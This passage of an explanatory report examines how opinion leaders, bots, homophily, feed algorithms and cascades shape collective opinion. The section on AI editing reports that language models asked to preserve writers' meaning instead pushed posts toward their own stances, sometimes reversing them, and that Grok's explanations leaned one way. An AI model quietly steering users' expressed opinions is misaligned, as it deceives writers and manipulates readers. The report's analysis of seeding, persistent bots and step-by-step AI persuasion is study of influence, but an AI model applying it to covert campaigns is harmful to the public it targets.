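| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80δ | 0.48δ | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50δ | 0.23δ | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.17δ | 0.11δ | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.80δ | 0.14δ | 7.2 | 1.4 |

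The DeGroot model gives the same result for the first and last towns because it lets conversation continue indefinitely. When people hold on to their own views, leaders who get only 2 percent of their followers' attention have little power, however rarely they listen in return. So a survey of how closely people listen to opinion leaders is more informative about seeding in this case than in the DeGroot model.

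Seeding suffers mainly when followers are stubborn. In the first town, doubling the followers' stubbornness to 0.6 halves the shift to 0.24δ, while doubling the leaders' stubbornness raises the shift slightly, to 0.52δ, because leaders who have adopted the new view hold on to it better. But λ measures resistance to neighbours, not to messages. Leaders who resist their neighbours probably resist messages too, and then δ would be small to begin with.

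If a campaign held the leaders permanently at the new position, for example by paying them, the shift would rise only to 0.53δ, so leaders would still have to move 1.9 times as far as ordinary people. Seeding is limited mostly because the ninety followers keep returning to their original opinions, which the message did not change.

These figures assume that the message changes people's original opinions, the ones they return to. If it changes only their current opinions, the effect fades on either route. With λ = 0.3, less than 3 percent of a broadcast's effect then remains after ten rounds. Whether persuasion lasts therefore matters much more in this model than in the DeGroot model, where even a temporary change of mind has a permanent effect.

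### Persuading a leader or fixing what the leader says

In one version of the model, being well connected gives a leader no advantage. *Opinion maximization in social networks* (Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas, 2013) separates a person's inner opinion, which stays fixed while people influence each other, from the opinion they express. Each person gives a weight of one to their own inner opinion and one to each contact's expressed opinion, or more if the tie is strong, so people with many contacts are less stubborn. If ties are mutual, the average expressed opinion ends up equal to the average inner opinion, whatever the shape of the network. Changing the best-connected person's inner opinion therefore moves the average as far as changing a recluse's by the same amount. The well-connected person's greater influence on others is cancelled out by their greater tendency to give way.

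The result changes if the campaign fixes what a person *says*. Suppose someone has 18 friends, each of whom knows nobody else in the group. If a message shifts this person's inner opinion by δ, the shifts across all 19 people add up to δ, as they would if the message had shifted a friend's inner opinion instead. But if the person keeps expressing an opinion δ higher, whatever the friends say, each friend moves halfway towards it and the shifts add up to 10δ. If one of the friends does this instead, the total is only 1.9δ.

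Gionis and colleagues think campaigns should target expressed opinions, which they consider easier to change than inner ones. That seems reasonable for a paid endorsement. But an opinion leader in the Decatur sense hears an argument, finds it convincing and keeps talking with friends who disagree. This is closer to a change of inner opinion, so the case for seeding is weaker if the campaign persuades leaders than if it hires them.

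The cancellation depends on mutual ties and this particular pattern of stubbornness. *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions* (2025) covers a more general setting, where resistance varies from person to person and some people's inner opinions count for more than others'. The cancellation also doesn't happen in the ten-leader town, because its leaders are as stubborn as everyone else and receive more attention than they give.

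Strong resistance can even reverse the ranking. *Resisting Influence* (2018) studies a model in which people hold one of two opinions and copy their neighbours, but sometimes switch back spontaneously to their native opinion. An outside influence does best by concentrating on the best-connected people when switching back is rare, but on the least connected when it is frequent. This is probably because someone who soon switches back has little time to persuade others, so only the direct effect counts, and people with few other contacts give an outside voice a larger share of their attention.

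### Voices that never change

A bot, or a person paid to repeat a line, may never update. In the DeGroot model, such a source gives all its weight to its own opinion. If there is only one such source and everyone listens to it, directly or through others, the whole population ends up with its opinion. This happens even if the source gets little attention. Suppose everyone in the ten-leader town starts at 50, and a bot at 100 gets 1 percent of each follower's attention and none of the leaders'. The town still ends at 100, although it takes about 340 rounds to get halfway.

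A source can bring a whole network to its view without being completely immovable. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, shows that opinions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model settle at an equilibrium that depends only on original opinions if at least one person is stubborn and everyone can hear everyone else through some chain. If only one person is stubborn, the equilibrium depends only on that person's original opinion. In such a network, someone who keeps just 1 percent weight on their original view would eventually bring a city of pure DeGroot averagers to that view.

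No real population behaves like this. The model wrongly assumes that only the source holds on to its view and that the source has unlimited time. With λ = 0.3 for all residents, the same bot moves the town's average from 50 to 50.6 and no further. If the bot had 1 percent of the attention of the ten leaders instead of the ninety followers, it would move the average by 0.55 points, almost as much. Leaders still matter for a persistent source, but the total effect stays small unless the source gets a lot of attention.

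Rival sources also limit a bot's influence, even if ordinary people aren't stubborn, and a new bot faces many of them. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) shows that when several sources never change their views, everyone else's opinion settles at a mixture of theirs. If every resident of a town gives 1 percent of their attention to a bot at 100 and 9 percent to established media at 50, the town ends at 55. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) interprets stubborn agents as leaders, political parties or media sources trying to influence everyone else, and finds that they produce lasting disagreement and opinions that never stop fluctuating.

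Studies of where to place stubborn agents usually assume that people will listen to them. In *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018), placing an agent means getting ordinary users to follow it, which gives it a share of their attention. Getting those followers is the hard part for a fake persona. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* suggests that well-connected people would make good stubborn agents, but a campaign can't simply assign them that role.

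### An AI that edits everyone's posts

Text from an AI writing assistant already has an audience, because it appears under the names of people whom readers follow. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined how this could affect collective opinion, starting with whether such editing is neutral. They asked nine language models from five families to improve human-written posts and to turn arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to keep the writer's voice and meaning. A set of automatic classifiers then scored each text before and after the edit, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

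The models shifted opinions in consistent directions. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, moved social media posts towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion, climate change and both politicians in the data, and towards "against" on atheism. Biases were broadly similar across model families. They correlated moderately with the opinions the models state when asked directly (r = 0.41), but on atheism the models expressed a positive opinion and still edited posts towards "against".

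Some edits reversed a post's position. Gemma turned 61 percent of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, and 0.4 percent of the posts in favour into posts against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, the figures were 19 and 0.9 percent. Classifier error may explain some of these reversals, since the classifiers matched human labels on only 82 percent of the feminism posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded reversals from their main analysis because a user would probably reject them, and the biases remained without them.

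They then put the editor into a Friedkin–Johnsen model. People respond to the edited version y of each neighbour's opinion x, where

y = m x + (1 − m) ν.

ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is how strongly the AI pulls other opinions towards ν. Substituting this into the averaging rule gives each person three influences: their original opinion with weight λ, their neighbours' real opinions with weight (1 − λ)m, and ν with weight (1 − λ)(1 − m). The last term is the "invisible neighbor", which acts like a source that everyone listens to and whose opinion never changes. At equilibrium, it pushes a person's opinion up or down depending on whether ν is above or below the opinions they would otherwise have heard.

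The paper compares this long-run shift with the one-off bias, the average change if the AI edited everybody's original opinion once. When everyone is equally stubborn and receives as much attention as they give, the average opinion shifts by the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, an average opinion of 50 and ν = 80, the one-off bias is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. The factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6, so the average eventually moves by 9.5 points. Social influence amplifies the effect of editing because the AI edits posts in every round. A person whose opinion has already shifted writes a new post, the AI pushes that post further, and the neighbours respond to the edited version.

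The formula's conditions give everyone the same influence, so no leaders are involved. The ten-leader town doesn't meet these conditions, but if everyone there starts at 50, the answer is again 9.5 points. With λ = 0.3, a single broadcast moves this town by exactly its direct effect, seeding moves it by about half the message's effect on leaders, and constant editing moves it by 1.6 times the one-off bias.

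An ordinary campaign can also repeat its message, but as in the DeGroot model, repetition helps seeding and broadcasting in the same proportion. The editor's advantage over a repeated broadcast is practical. It needs no new contact for each repetition, and the platform or AI company that runs it can reach people through friends they already trust, which is access that outside campaigners normally lack.

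Amplification occurs only if people aren't too stubborn. The factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which is impossible once λ reaches 0.5. Even with the lightest edits, the factor can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 for λ = 0.3 and 9 for λ = 0.1.

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the model on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower ties. They randomly assigned users opinions in two camps, let some of them use an editor with Gemma's measured biases, and simulated 100 rounds. As more users adopted the editor, average opinion on abortion moved further in the direction of its bias. With 60 percent of users adopting it, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the editor's bias favoured the minority. Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar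 results.

The figure of 8.9 is the top of the range. The simple formula gives a factor that large only if λ is about 0.1 or lower, but it applies only loosely to these simulations because the edits were non-linear and some users had far more followers than others. The simulations used a real network, but with assumed stubbornness values and no measurements of how people's opinions changed.

A platform may be able to choose the direction of the bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to add context for readers. They ran its published instructions on 78 posts about abortion. Of the claims Grok generated about pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. Of the claims about pro-life posts, most supported the post and only 4 percent opposed it. The imbalance came mainly from one guideline, which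 was to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The audit covered one topic and posts from 2016, and it doesn't show that readers changed their minds.

### What the editing model leaves out

The model assumes that users who adopt the editor accept every edit, which is close to the truth. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues and then to edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's text only 23 percent of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. In a follow-up, warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect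 on their editing or their preference. People might take more care with a post under their own name that colleagues will read. LinkedIn withdrew its post-improvement feature in 2026, after more than two years, so it is also uncertain how often people will use such tools on social networks.

In the same study, readers rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. This differs from the distortion in the model, where the editor pulls everyone towards ν and makes opinions more alike. Exaggeration pushes the two sides apart, but it can still move the average if one side is ahead. If λ is 0.3 and the AI stretches every opinion's distance from 50 by 10 percent, a population that starts with an average of 55 ends at about 56.5, while an evenly balanced one stays at 50. Real assistants may both exaggerate opinions and pull them towards ν, in which case the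 effect on a topic would depend on the AI's own leaning and on which side already has more support.

The model also keeps trust fixed, but AI editing may change it. In an experiment with real money, Röttger and colleagues found that readers entrusted AI-assisted writers with 1.6 pence more, out of 20, than unassisted writers. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human-written ones. Both effects were concentrated in the paragraphs where AI had most changed how the writer came across. The readers had not been told about the AI. If people knew that a friend's post was largely machine-written, they might give it less weight, which would reduce the influence of both the friend and the invisible neighbour.

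## How does homophily affect what leaders can pass on?

The followers in the ten-leader town are all alike, but real populations divide by party, class, age and religion. Homophily along these lines can help seeding by making followers trust a leader more, or it can hurt seeding by keeping her message inside the group they share.

With λ = 0.3, if similarity makes followers trust leaders more and raises the weight they give them from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift from seeding roughly doubles, from 0.23δ to 0.48δ. The size of that increase in trust is an assumption in the network models, so it has to be measured in experiments on source credibility.

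Homophily also affects how much a group can learn from its own members. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) models people who learn about a risky choice by watching others try it. Homophily can help a group whose members each observe many people, because plenty of people like them will have tried it. If members observe only a few people, hardly anyone in the group takes the risk, and homophily keeps them from observing the outsiders who did.

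### How slowly separated groups agree

*How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (Golub and Jackson, 2012) adds groups to the DeGroot model by making ties more likely within a group than between groups. For two groups of equal size, its measure of homophily, h, is the share of ties within groups minus the share between them. It is 0 if people ignore group membership when forming ties and 1 if the groups have no contact.

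Let p now stand for the weight that each person puts on their own group, leaving 1 − p for the other. If A and B are the two groups' average opinions, then in the next round

A(t+1) = pA(t) + (1 − p)B(t)

B(t+1) = (1 − p)A(t) + pB(t).

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the gap between the groups is multiplied by 2p − 1, which equals h, every round. At p = 0.9, the gap shrinks by 20 percent each round and takes about 10 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting size. At p = 0.99, it shrinks by only 2 percent each round, and the same reduction takes about 114 rounds.

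Population size matters much less. Golub and Jackson prove that a large population takes roughly log(n)/log(1/h) to come very close to agreement, to within a factor of two. Going from 10,000 people to 100 million therefore only doubles the time. Nearly all of this time is spent resolving disagreement between groups, because members of a large, well-connected group agree with each other almost immediately.

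Making more friends doesn't help either. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson 2008), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of someone with nine friends of her own type and one of another. If she doubles her friends to eighteen and two, outsiders still supply only 10 percent of what she hears. The paper adds that software for finding friends could slow agreement if people use it mainly to find others like themselves.

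If people tell everyone they know, and hearing it once is enough, news travels faster when people have more ties, but homophily makes little difference because a few ties between groups are enough to carry it across. A leader's message may therefore reach the other group quickly but still take a very long time to persuade it. An idea that people adopt only after several of their contacts have done so, a pattern known as complex contagion, probably has more trouble spreading between groups.

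Golub and Jackson open with a real disagreement that barely narrowed. In October 2004, 47 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats in a US poll believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Sixteen months later, the figures were 41 and 7 percent. At that rate, the gap would take about 28 years to shrink tenfold. Two polls can't show that homophily slowed the convergence, though. In the model, belief among Democrats should have risen towards the Republican level, but it fell in both parties, probably because both were responding to the same news.

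### Seeds in one group or in both

This example uses two copies of the ten-leader town, A and B, with 20 leaders and 180 followers in total. Everyone gives a share p of their attention to their own group and the rest to the other, and divides each share between leaders and followers as before (a = 0.4, b = 0.1). Anyone who receives the message directly moves by 5 points. The campaign can seed all ten leaders in A, seed five leaders in each group, or broadcast to all 200 people. Each table cell gives the average shift in group A, then in group B.

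| Route | λ = 0, after 10 rounds, p = 0.9 | λ = 0, after 10 rounds, p = 0.99 | λ = 0.3, final, p = 0.9 | λ = 0.3, final, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten leaders in A | 2.2 / 1.8 | 3.6 / 0.4 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 2.3 / 0.1 |
| Five leaders in each group | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Broadcast to everyone | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 |

If nobody holds on to their original views, the effect of seeding group A eventually spreads evenly, and both groups end up 2 points higher. Homophily only delays this. If people do hold on to their original views, the difference between the groups is permanent, and at p = 0.99 group B moves by less than a tenth of a point.

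Homophily doesn't reduce the average shift across all 200 people. Seeding ten leaders moves that average by 2 points without stubbornness and by 1.2 points with it, whichever group the leaders belong to and whatever p is. One leader is still worth as many random contacts as before. This result depends on the groups being the same size and equally attentive to each other, but it suggests that homophily is mainly a problem for campaigns that care *who* changes their mind.

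Most political campaigns care which group their message reaches. The leaders most willing to repeat it probably belong to the group that already agrees with it, where there are fewer minds left to change. Seeding both groups avoids this problem in the model, but the campaign then has to find leaders on the other side who will pass its message on, which it wouldn't have to do with a broadcast.

Separation between groups matters more when there is a deadline. Golub and Jackson apply their model to a vote on a factual question, such as whether a threat to national security is real. Suppose a majority group makes up 60 percent of voters, and 40 percent of its members start with correct information, compared with 80 percent of the minority. Overall, 56 percent start out right, so an immediate vote would give the correct answer. But once each group has pooled its own information, the whole majority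 favors the wrong answer and outvotes the minority. The majority needs 5 rounds of further discussion to correct itself at h = 0.8, and 49 rounds at h = 0.98. A campaign that misleads a large group shortly before an election could therefore succeed even if the rest of the population would eventually have changed that group's mind.

### When people ignore distant views

In Golub and Jackson's model, people give a little weight to the other group however much they disagree with it. The bounded confidence model that Hegselmann and Krause (2002) study in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* does not make this assumption. Each person averages their own opinion with every opinion within a fixed distance of it and ignores the rest. Lorenz (2007), in the survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, credits Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues with developing a similar model independently.

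Suppose ten people hold an opinion of 30, ten hold 70, and everyone ignores views more than 25 points from their own. The groups are 40 points apart, so they ignore each other and their opinions never change.

Adding one leader at 50, which brings the total to 21 people, ends a disagreement that would otherwise be permanent. She is 20 points from both groups, so both listen to her. After one round the groups are at 31.8 and 68.2, and after five rounds they are just under 25 points apart. That is close enough for them to hear each other directly, and in the next round everybody arrives at 50.

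The leader can bridge the groups if her starting opinion is anywhere from 45 to 55. At 60, however, she is too far from the lower group, so she merges with the upper one and the split remains. No single leader could bridge groups more than 50 points apart, which is twice the distance people tolerate, although a chain of several moderates might. Simulations also show that a mixture of open-minded and closed-minded people can reach consensus even when a population made up entirely of either type would not.

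This sort of bridging isn't much use to a campaign that wants to move opinion in one direction, because the average stays at 50, where it was before the leader arrived. If she argued for 90 and never changed her mind, the group at 70 would gradually join her while the group at 30 ignored her. The average would rise to about 60, and the groups would end up 60 points apart.

Bounded confidence also limits a broadcast, which until now has had the advantage of starting in every group. If people treat a broadcast like any other opinion, one arguing for 90 has no effect on anybody at 30. AI could partly restore the advantage by arguing with each person for a position close to their own. That would be persuasion in small steps, and the model doesn't cover whether people would notice or resent it.

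### Followers who would have agreed anyway

Homophily also makes leaders look more influential than they are. Suppose a leader endorses a candidate, and 32 percent of her followers then support that candidate, compared with 10 percent of the public. She seems to have added 22 points. But if her followers are like her, perhaps 30 percent would have supported the candidate anyway, and she added only 2 points.

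Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, measured how large this error can be. They tracked daily adoption of Yahoo! Go, a mobile phone service, in an instant-messaging network of 27.4 million people for five months after its launch. They also had data on users' behaviour, demographics and location. Counting how often people adopted after their friends did would have mixed influence with similarity. So they matched users whose friends had adopted with users who, judging by these data, were just as likely to have friends who had adopted, but had none. They then compared how many in each group went on to adopt.

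Earlier methods overestimated influence by 300 to 700 percent, or four to eight times the true figure. Aral and colleagues attribute more than half of the apparent contagion to homophily. They studied the adoption of a phone service, and the error could be larger or smaller for changes in political opinion. If the error were the same, a leader who seemed as influential as eight random contacts would really be as influential as one or two.

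Matching can only control for similarities that researchers have measured. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010), Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas explain why this is a general problem. Suppose Ann and Bob are friends because both distrust the government, a trait that no dataset records. Ann shares a conspiracy theory on Monday and Bob shares it on Tuesday. Ann's post is evidence that she distrusts the government, and because people with this trait befriend each other, it is also evidence that Bob does. Her post therefore predicts his even if he never saw it.

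When two connected people share a theory, knowing who posted it first doesn't show whether one influenced the other or they were simply alike. Controlling for age, income or past behaviour doesn't either, unless these capture everything that both brought the two together and made them likely to share the theory. Shalizi and Thomas show that homophily can also look like influence in one-sided ties. If Bob follows Ann but she doesn't follow him, homophily alone can make his behaviour track hers more closely than hers tracks his, a pattern some researchers had hoped to use as evidence of influence. Conversely, if an opinion happens to catch on in one group and people copy it from each other, the group's traits can appear to have caused the opinion.

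Separating a leader's influence from homophily takes strong assumptions or an experiment. If researchers randomly choose which leaders receive a message, followers of the chosen leaders are on average no more inclined to agree with it than followers of the others, so any later difference between the two groups is due to the message. Observational claims that a leader drove a trend deserve much less confidence. This includes claims about fake personas, which may simply attract people who already agree with them.

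### How separate political networks are

Few studies measure political ties directly, partly because profiles rarely reveal people's politics. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found only two suitable datasets from Twitter. In one, from the 2012 US election, 33 percent of liberal users followed at least one conservative, and 20 percent of conservatives followed at least one liberal. In the other, from 2020, 21.5 percent of the ties among about 4,000 US legislators crossed party lines.

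If legislators divided their attention equally among their ties, and the parties were equally large, this would mean p = 0.785 and h = 0.57. The gap between the parties would then shrink tenfold in about four rounds, which doesn't happen in American legislatures. The gap probably persists because legislators follow opponents to keep an eye on them. A tie that crosses party lines may carry hardly any trust, so estimates of homophily based on ties alone can make groups look much more open to each other than they are.

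The newest evidence suggests that the division increasingly runs between whole platforms. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links shared on six platforms around the 2020 and 2024 US elections. On Twitter, now X, the share of links going to left and centre-left sources fell from 64 to 44 percent. In 2024, Bluesky's users leaned strongly left and Truth Social's leaned far to the right. Engagement on Twitter in 2020 was more like engagement on Bluesky in 2024 than on X in 2024. The combined political leanings of X and Bluesky users in 2024 were also similar to those of Twitter users in 2020, so people who once shared a platform appear to have moved apart.

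This matters for seeding because a leader on one platform can reach people on another only if someone carries the message across. But the study counted links to rated news sites, and it estimated politics only for users who shared at least ten posts. Those users are probably more partisan than most.

Other measures make Bluesky look less extreme. *Who Talks to Whom* (Li and Chen, 2026) examined replies in conversations about Biden and Trump in June 2024, using a language model to classify the politics of each post. On Truth Social, right-leaning users dominated the largest communities, and nearly all of the 20 most central users wrote posts typical of the platform as a whole. On Bluesky, opinions in the largest communities clustered around the political centre, and the most central users were less typical of the platform. People often reply to argue, so a reply network can look mixed even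 when few people trust the other side. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) gives more support to the picture of separate platforms. It reports a fairly homogeneous user base in which people with a single stance often dominate a discussion. It also found that users who agree on one issue don't consistently agree on others, so a group closed to a message on one topic may be open to a message on another.

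### How feeds change who hears whom

People who follow a leader may not see her posts, because most platforms use an algorithm to choose what each person sees. Researchers can measure the algorithm's effect by comparing its feed with a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a person follows.

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) measured how follow networks and Twitter's algorithm each affected the political leaning of feeds during the 2022 US midterm elections. They used 18 automated accounts that followed people but never posted or liked anything, and scored the people whose posts appeared in each feed from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The average score was 1.54 points further right for accounts with right-leaning networks than for those with left-leaning networks. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved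 the average only 0.12 points to the right. The choice of whom to follow, where homophily operates, therefore had about thirteen times as much effect on the average as the algorithm.

The algorithm may matter more for accounts that respond to what they see. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for about three weeks after the 2024 presidential election. AI agents with assigned political views decided which posts to like and whom to follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed left-leaning accounts 22 percent more right-leaning content and right-leaning accounts 25 percent more. It showed right-leaning accounts 17 percent less left-leaning content, with no clear change in the amount shown to left-leaning accounts. On X at that time, a leader on the right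 therefore had a better chance of reaching the other side than a leader on the left.

The feed also showed right-leaning accounts 38 percent more posts from authors with above-median followings than the chronological feed did, while it showed left-leaning accounts 11 percent fewer. A campaign that chose its seeds by follower count could therefore badly misjudge how many people would see their posts.

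Feeds can also change whom people follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users of X to the chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, their chronological feeds would have shown 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Duskin and colleagues' comparison therefore probably understates the algorithm's importance, because it treats the follow network as independent of the feed. The trust weights, which the models hold fixed, also depend partly on the platform's decisions.

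People who switched to the algorithmic feed also moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, although their party loyalties didn't change. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. The algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, but their views seem to have hardly changed. The sample was too small to establish this difference between the parties firmly, but it is what bounded confidence would predict: messages that cross the political divide mostly persuade people who already hold fairly similar views.

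## Do well-connected people spread a message further in simulated networks?

In the averaging models, a message weakens as it passes from the people it reaches directly to everyone else. Yes-or-no decisions, such as joining a protest or sharing a story, can spread without weakening. Someone who joins a protest because a friend did is as much a protester as the friend, and can recruit others just as effectively. The resulting chain of adoptions, which starts from one person or a few, is called a cascade. A single seed can in principle set off a cascade through a whole population, so seeding looks much more effective in adoption models than in averaging models, though the seed may not need to be an opinion leader.

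### The threshold rule

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd on the brink of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of rioters they need to see before joining in. Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, use his example to show how fragile this process is. If one person riots unprompted, a second joins after seeing one rioter, a third after seeing two, and so on, everyone ends up rioting. But if the person with a threshold of three has a threshold of four instead, the riot stops at three people. The two crowds differ only in that one person's threshold, and nobody in either has special influence.

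In a large population, people mostly see what their own contacts do, so in the network version of the rule, each person adopts once a fixed share of their contacts has adopted. With a threshold of 18 percent, someone with five contacts adopts after one of them does, someone with six needs two, and someone with twelve needs three. Well-connected people are harder to win over through their contacts, because each contact makes up a smaller share of the total.

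### Who starts large cascades?

Watts and Dodds used this rule in their 2007 simulations to test whether influential people start larger cascades. They simulated populations of 10,000 people with randomly chosen ties and defined "influentials" as the 10 percent who influenced the most others. Each run started with one adopter and continued until nobody else changed. They called a cascade "global" if it reached more than 1,000 people.

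Global cascades depended mainly on how many people the average person influenced. If this number was very low, most people adopted as soon as one contact did, but adoption soon ran out of ties to spread along. If it was high, hardly anyone adopted after seeing just one adopter, so adoption didn't spread from a single starter. Global cascades occurred only in between, in a range called the cascade window, where almost anyone could start one. For a threshold of 18 percent, Watts and Dodds give examples near the window's two edges, with averages of 1.5 and 5.75 people.

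When people directly influence three others on average, an influential influences about six, but the cascades that influentials started were barely larger than those started by average people. Influentials have little room to do better because most people can already start a global cascade. In a rough calculation for a large random network, about 87 percent of randomly chosen people would set one off, compared with nearly 100 percent of people with six contacts. Two randomly chosen people starting together would succeed about 98 percent of the time.

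Influentials had a larger advantage near the edges of the window, where cascades are barely possible. But their advantage in cascade size exceeded their advantage in direct influence only in a narrow band near the upper edge.

Well-connected people might still matter for passing a message along. Watts and Dodds found that early adopters in global cascades influenced more people than average in sparse networks and fewer in dense ones. In both cases, the early adopters' average was well below that of the top 10 percent. People with many contacts can pass an idea on to more others, but they are slow to adopt it under the threshold rule. The cascades spread mostly through easily influenced people who influenced other easily influenced people.

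A lower threshold represents a more appealing idea or a more receptive public. If AI makes messages more persuasive, it could therefore make large cascades more common. It wouldn't necessarily make influentials more valuable, because changing the threshold affected them and everyone else in much the same way.

Real people's thresholds may also be too high for one person to start a global cascade. Watts and Dodds cite an experiment in which people trying to anticipate the majority choice of a 24-person group behaved as if their threshold were one half. At that threshold, nobody can start a global cascade alone in a large random network of this kind.

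High thresholds favour a broadcast because it can start with many people at once. Suppose everyone in a town of 10,000 can see what everyone else is doing and joins in once 18 percent have done so. A campaign that wins over 1,000 opinion leaders stops at those 1,000, or 10 percent of the town, while a broadcast that directly persuades 1,800 people brings in everyone.

### Stars, groups and infections

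In these random networks, nobody is vastly more influential than average. When people influence three others on average, the most influential person among 10,000 influences about 12. Watts and Dodds therefore also built networks with the same average in which the most influential person influences 119. They call such people "hyperinfluentials".

In networks where a few people held much of the influence, the top 10 percent, or hyperinfluentials, started cascades more than ten times as large as average at the lower edge of the cascade window, though they had only about six times the average direct influence. But this concentration left everyone else with less influence, including the early adopters who keep a cascade going. Across most of the window, hyperinfluentials therefore started smaller cascades than ordinary people did in the more equal networks.

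Watts and Dodds doubted that hyperinfluentials exist, because they knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others. Some online influencers may now influence more than that, though Watts and Dodds would probably count this as media influence.

Dividing the population into groups made influentials less important. In some networks where people knew mainly members of their own group, influentials even started smaller cascades than average people. They tended to belong to groups with many other influentials, who are hard to influence under the threshold rule.

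The researchers also tried an infection-like rule, in which each contact with an adopter carries the same chance of adoption, however many others have adopted. Well-connected people are then easier to win over because they have more chances to adopt, and a dense network no longer blocks cascades. Influentials still started only slightly larger cascades than average people, and their advantage never matched their extra direct influence, even when hyperinfluentials were present. In sparse networks, hyperinfluentials were among the first to adopt regardless of who started the cascade. This probably explains much of the result, since a campaign gains little by recruiting someone the cascade would soon reach anyway.

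### Choosing the best seeds

Choosing the people with the most contacts is a crude way to pick seeds, because their contacts may overlap. Suppose Ann can reach 10 people. Bea can reach 9, but Ann can also reach 8 of them. Cal can reach 5 people, none of whom Ann or Bea can reach. Ann and Bea have the most contacts, but together they reach only 11 people, while Ann and Cal reach 15.

Influence maximization is the problem of finding the group of seeds that produces the largest expected cascade. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studies it in two models. One is a threshold model in which each person's threshold is random and unknown. The other is the independent cascade model, in which adoption spreads like an infection. Each new adopter gets one chance to persuade each contact who hasn't adopted, and succeeds with a fixed probability.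 The cascade ends when new adopters have no one left to try.

Finding the best group of seeds is NP-hard in both models, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. Kempe and colleagues instead analysed a greedy algorithm that uses repeated simulations to estimate cascade sizes. It first picks the person who would produce the largest expected cascade alone, then the person who would add most to that cascade, and so on until it has enough seeds. The resulting expected cascade is always at least about 63 percent as large as the best possible.

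To see why, suppose it is decided in advance whether persuasion would succeed across each tie. A person then adopts if a chain of successful ties connects them to a seed. Each seed reaches a fixed set of people, and a new seed adds only those the others didn't reach, so returns diminish as seeds are added. If the campaign wants k seeds, there is always an available person whose addition would close at least 1/k of the gap between the current cascade and the best possible one. Choosing such a person each time leaves at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap after k steps, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent.

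In simulations on large networks of scientific collaborators, the greedy algorithm did significantly better than choosing the best-connected or most central people. But the guarantee fails if everyone has a known, fixed threshold such as one half. Kempe and colleagues show that no efficient method can then guarantee a result close to the best unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists think unlikely. So if people adopt only after many of their friends have, a campaign may be unable to work out whom to seed, even with a complete map of the network.

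### A few more random seeds

Influence maximization compares groups of the same size. A campaign could also ignore the network and contact a few more people. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, conclude that in the independent cascade model, either contacting slightly more people at random spreads the message further than contacting the best possible smaller group, or even the best group doesn't spread it far.

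A 2018 draft of the paper (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2018) illustrates the first possibility with a star-shaped network, in which one person in the centre knows everybody and everybody else knows only the centre. Each attempt to pass the message on succeeds half the time. Seeding the centre reaches about half the population, while a single random seed reaches about a quarter on average, because half the time the message never gets to the centre. But the centre is easy to reach because it has so many contacts. With six random seeds, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − (1/2)^6, so they achieve about 98 percent of what seeding the centre would.

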